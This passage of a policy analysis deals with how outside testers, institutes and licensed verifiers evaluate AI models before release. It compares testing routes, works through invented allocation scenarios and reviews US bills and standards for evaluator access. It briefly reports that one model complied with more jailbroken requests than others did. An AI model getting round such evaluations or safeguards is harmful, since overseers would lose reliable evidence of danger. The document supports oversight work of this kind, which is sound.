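| Charity or university | When researchers are free | Whatever the developer grants | Specialist | Stronger if there is no fee | Usually negotiable | Staff time and model usage |
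| Institute research project or joint exercise | Depends on the project | Varies | Specialist | Fairly strong | Often research findings | Mainly staff time |
| Open tools with an outside check | Whenever the developer chooses | Full for the developer, less for the checker | Mostly public tests | Weak unless the checker chooses the tests | Up to the developer, unless agreed otherwise | Staff, computing and any checker's fee |
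| Public flaw reports | Usually after release | Same as any user's | Depends on who takes part | Strong for the finder, but the developer handles the report | Depends on the reporting policy | Staff time and any rewards |
| Publishing the weights | After release | Full for the model, none for company documents | Specialist, possibly classified | Strong | Up to the tester | No fee, but no way to recall the model |

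A smaller developer can pay a commercial evaluator for specialists' time, computing power and a test date before launch. For an ordinary cyber test, a well-paid evaluator with good access to the model could do work comparable to a government institute's, and might spend longer on it than an institute with a queue of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer of any size can offer other things that make a test valuable, such as a version of the model with safeguards turned off, access to internal documents or permission to publish unfavorable findings. A smaller developer could give an evaluator better terms than OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI kept the right to block some conclusions.

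Developers cannot buy an assessment from METR or a place on CAISI's or AISI's testing schedule. A private firm that a developer hires cannot use classified information without the government's permission, which limits what the firm can conclude about weapons.

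## Should every developer get the same testing?

Developers probably shouldn't all get the same testing, but each should have a fair chance to be tested. If testers spent as many expert hours on a start-up's customer-service model as on GPT-6 Astra, they would waste most of that time. Unequal testing is harder to defend when a developer can't find out how testers choose models, apply for a test, or learn why nobody tested its model. Several proposals would change this, but most had not been adopted by the start of December 2026.

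### Why test unequally?

A test is worth running if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose *p* is the chance that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has found, *d* is the chance that the test would find it, and *H* is the harm people could prevent by knowing in time. The value of the test is then roughly:

*p* × *d* × *H*

A leading model has a higher *p* and *H* than a follower because it may do something no earlier model could. If the leader has a *p* of 20% and an *H* of 100, and the follower has a *p* of 5% and an *H* of 10, the same test is worth 40 times as much on the leader.

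Brundage and colleagues apply similar reasoning to audits, recommending their lowest assurance level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the more demanding second level for the companies closest to the state of the art. Representative Jay Obernolte said his FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But the largest developers don't necessarily build the most advanced models, and the formula supports a focus only on the most advanced models.

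Unequal testing also spares companies whose models pose little risk. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closer to treating all companies alike. Companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority, which would also manage government testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is an outline that hasn't been introduced as a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". Only high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in government facilities, so testing would still differ between models.

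### Where the case for unequal testing is weak

Open-weight models trail the leaders by only about four to eight months, depending on what the institutes measure. Brundage and colleagues call any general-purpose model within a year of the state of the art "frontier", which would include DeepSeek V4 Pro. The small gap is a good objection to choosing models for testing by the size of their developer, but a weaker objection to choosing them by capability, because a capability rule would also cover DeepSeek's model.

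After testing a leading model, testers know roughly what a slightly weaker one might be able to do, but not whether it will refuse harmful requests. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with far more jailbroken requests than American models did. A weaker model can therefore add to the danger by giving people help that a stronger one withholds. Testing safeguards takes much less work than measuring everything a model can do, so followers may need a short safeguard test even if they don't need a full evaluation.

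Testers should also be careful about applying one model's results to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A result that may not hold for the same model in a new setting is even less certain to hold for another company's model.

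A small company could reach a dangerous capability in at least two ways. It could build a narrow model, such as one for designing proteins, with far less computing power than a general-purpose model needs, or it could train somebody else's open-weight model further. The FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) appears to cover the second case, because it counts the computing power used for the original training as well as any later fine-tuning. There seems to be no well-documented case of a small company overtaking the leading developers in a dangerous capability either way. The possibility that one could is a reason to monitor small companies, but not to test all of them fully.

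The remaining objection is about who has power over testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and the infrastructure companies that profit from the AI boom are currently writing the rules for outside evaluation, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Adan and colleagues separate the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computing power, data and model access it needs. A tester who designs the evaluation decides what counts as dangerous, while a developer who controls those resources decides whether the test can happen. A smaller developer that no tester is interested in has little influence over either decision for the market as a whole.

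There is no public evidence that a tester has turned away a small company to please a large one. But testers that choose developers privately can't easily show that they choose fairly. Developers would have an equal chance to be tested if testers applied the same published criteria to all of them and gave a reason for each refusal. OpenAI might still get ten tests and Cohere none under those rules.

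### Twenty tests for 42 models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute can run 20 full tests a year. Large developers want tests for 12 models, and other developers want them for 30. Seven of the large developers' models and three of the other developers' models have a dangerous ability that a full test would reveal, but the institute doesn't know this when it chooses which models to test.

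The institute can rank the models by computing power and public benchmark scores. The top 15 include all 12 models from large developers and three others, one of which is dangerous. Another dangerous model is among the next five. The last dangerous one is a small biology model that ranks near the bottom.

| Rule | Tests for large developers / others | Dangerous models found, on average | What goes unexamined |
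|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, in random order | 5.7 / 14.3 | 4.8 | Models whose developers apply late, including leading ones |
| First come, first served, with large developers quickest to apply | 12 / 8 | 7.8 | Most other developers' models, whatever their risk |
| Capability threshold that admits the top 20 | 12 / 8 | 9 | Narrow models with low general scores, such as the biology model |
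| Top 15, plus five places drawn by lottery from the remaining applicants | 12 / 8 | 8.4 | Most of the 27 lower-ranked models |

First come, first served favors companies with staff who can apply early, though it looks neutral. Using the capability threshold identifies the largest number of dangerous models because this ranking happens to predict danger well. If the institute reserves five places for randomly chosen models, it finds slightly fewer dangerous models on average. One of the five models that lose their place is dangerous, while five chosen at random from the remaining 27 include an average of only 0.37 dangerous models.

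The reserved places also help an institute learn how often its ranking is wrong, which it can't do if it never tests low-ranked models. Two or three random tests a year would provide some evidence and use less testing capacity than five.

A developer that suspects its model is dangerous may not apply to a testing lottery. Reserved places may therefore do more for the reputations of careful small companies than for public safety. The institute should also keep testing open-weight models that nobody has submitted.

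A short screening test might work better than any of the four rules. If it took a tenth of the effort of a full test, screening all 30 models from the other developers would take as much effort as three full tests. That would leave 17 full tests, one for each of the 12 large-developer models and five for models the screen flagged. If the screen caught each dangerous model 80% of the time and raised no more than two false alarms, the institute would find 9.4 dangerous models on average. NIST has launched a programme of standardised evaluations on test data the developer hasn't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. These evaluations could serve as a screen if they covered dangerous abilities.

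### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to developers that opted in and paid a fee. A smaller developer wouldn't need contacts in the field to find an auditor. The clearinghouse would also help finance new auditing firms.

The federation compares this with company accounts, which accredited outsiders audit under the supervision of an independent board. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight themselves, so Congress should let them supervise private auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. There is no sign yet of a bill to create the federation's clearinghouse.

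The main objection is that an opt-in system may miss the developers that most need auditing. As a partial answer, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. Fees could also put off smaller companies, but the clearinghouse could base them on revenue. At 0.01% of revenue, for example, the invented companies from the legal comparison would pay $2 million (Alder), $30,000 (Birch) and $500 (Cedar).

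### Licensed verifiers

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

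The verifier would get access to company materials and report to CAISI. CAISI could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to verifiers and large developers. Transformer notes that a developer would not have to follow its auditor's recommendations.

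Congress never took up the draft as a single bill, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, keeps the licensing system. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes requirements that vary with a developer's size. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a verifier, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, puts the thresholds for that group at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A company with $1 billion in revenue would have needed a verifier under the June draft but not under the July bill.

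Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill and expects it to create a competitive market of verifiers. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Its future is uncertain. Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), which cites Politico. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump can veto its bills, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios'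 *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Critics could reasonably object that licensing would write the two tiers into law. Supporters can reply that the legal burden would fall on the top tier, and that a smaller developer could presumably still hire a licensed verifier. The June draft also protects verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. This could make them careless, but it might also attract new firms that couldn't afford a lawsuit. CAISI could limit carelessness by revoking licences, provided it had enough staff to notice the problem.

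### AEF-1 and standard levels of access

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for the conditions of a test. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR describes as an industry group, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Adan and colleagues summarise its demands:

- The evaluator can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internals.
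- It has enough computing power and time to explore the model and repeat tests.
- It decides the scope and methods, and how to present its findings.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). This shows demand for standards in general, but the signatories may not support AEF-1 specifically.

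Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be judged by the standard. The standard can't make a developer grant access or make a tester accept a small client. But a smaller developer can offer the same conditions as OpenAI, and a buyer could use AEF-1 to check whether the resulting test was serious.

Standard access levels would make such comparisons more precise. Charnock and colleagues matched three levels to the EU Code and named them AL1, AL2 and AL3. They range from questions and answers only to full access. AL2 can include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If each report stated the access level used, a reader could compare a smaller developer's test with a larger one's without seeing either contract.

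The EU's AI Office hasn't publicly adopted the levels. The biggest objection is security, because evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and those who work for several developers may pass one developer's information to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend controlled interfaces, accounts that expire automatically and rooms where evaluators can read documents on site. These precautions take staff time that a small company may not have, though an open-weight developer has already made public most of what they protect.

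### Published rules for choosing models

An institute could publish its selection criteria, the number of applications it received and why it turned developers down. No prominent organisation seems to be campaigning for this as a separate reform, and AISI has published only broad criteria.

A law could set the rule instead. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the Commerce Department define "covered" models by regulation. Developers would then have to let the NSA review them for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That would protect a small company from an indefinite wait, but it would also let developers release dangerous models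 untested whenever the NSA was too busy to review them. The bill is in committee.

If an institute publishes a threshold for testing, developers could try to stay just below it. This is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but not the whole selection process. The institute can publish its main criteria and also pick a few models at random, so that a developer just below the threshold can't be sure of avoiding a test.

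### Accepting another institute's results

Institutes would have more time for new developers if they didn't repeat each other's work. In the earlier example, if a foreign institute had already tested six of the 12 models from large developers, the first institute could accept those results and test six other models instead. A developer without an agreement in Washington could also have its model tested in London, and both governments could accept the result.

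Scale AI's 2025 offer included sharing one set of results with a global network of institutes, and the memorandum between CAISI and AISI also covers sharing tests. Jefferson Public Radio, citing the Finnish foreign ministry, reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. None of these arrangements is known to require one institute to accept another's results.

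Governments have good reasons to hesitate. Their institutes test for different things, and Gottheimer argues that even capable outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack security clearances. Governments could start with subjects that don't need secret information, such as resistance to jailbreaks, while running their own classified tests. A political dispute could still interrupt the arrangement, as the American request to withhold models from AISI showed.

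Recognition could also give more power to the few institutes that ran the models in the joint exercises Adan and colleagues studied. If other countries simply accepted those institutes' results, developers might worry less about harms in Kiswahili than about harms in English. Shared results would be more useful to Kenya if its institute could choose some of the tests and repeat them.

### Could accreditation create a second bottleneck?

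Accreditation could help developers find competent evaluators, but it could also leave them with too few to choose from. Suppose a regulator licenses five evaluators, and each can do four audits a year, for a total of 20. If eight very large developers each need continuous assessment that takes as much work as two ordinary audits, they will use up the capacity for 16. Every other developer then competes for the remaining four audits, probably at a high price.

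Entry requirements can make this worse. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund to pay for assessments, and would require assessors to have strong internal security and a track record in red-teaming. Both requirements are sensible, but a new firm can't build a track record without clients, who may also require one. The rule would therefore favour evaluators that have already worked with the largest developers.

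Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, and letting firms work together or subcontract. A small team could then qualify to test cyberattack skills without employing biologists. A regulator could also require each licensed verifier to reserve some of its time for smaller clients, although large developers would probably pay more as a result.

Looser entry rules might admit firms that leak secrets or approve every model they test. The regulator could limit that risk by certifying each firm for a specific level of access. A firm that only sends questions to a model and reads the answers needs less security than one that handles the model's parameters, so new firms could start with AL1 tests and qualify for deeper ones later. But smaller developers would mostly get the least experienced evaluators, and buyers might give those evaluators' reports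 less weight than METR's.
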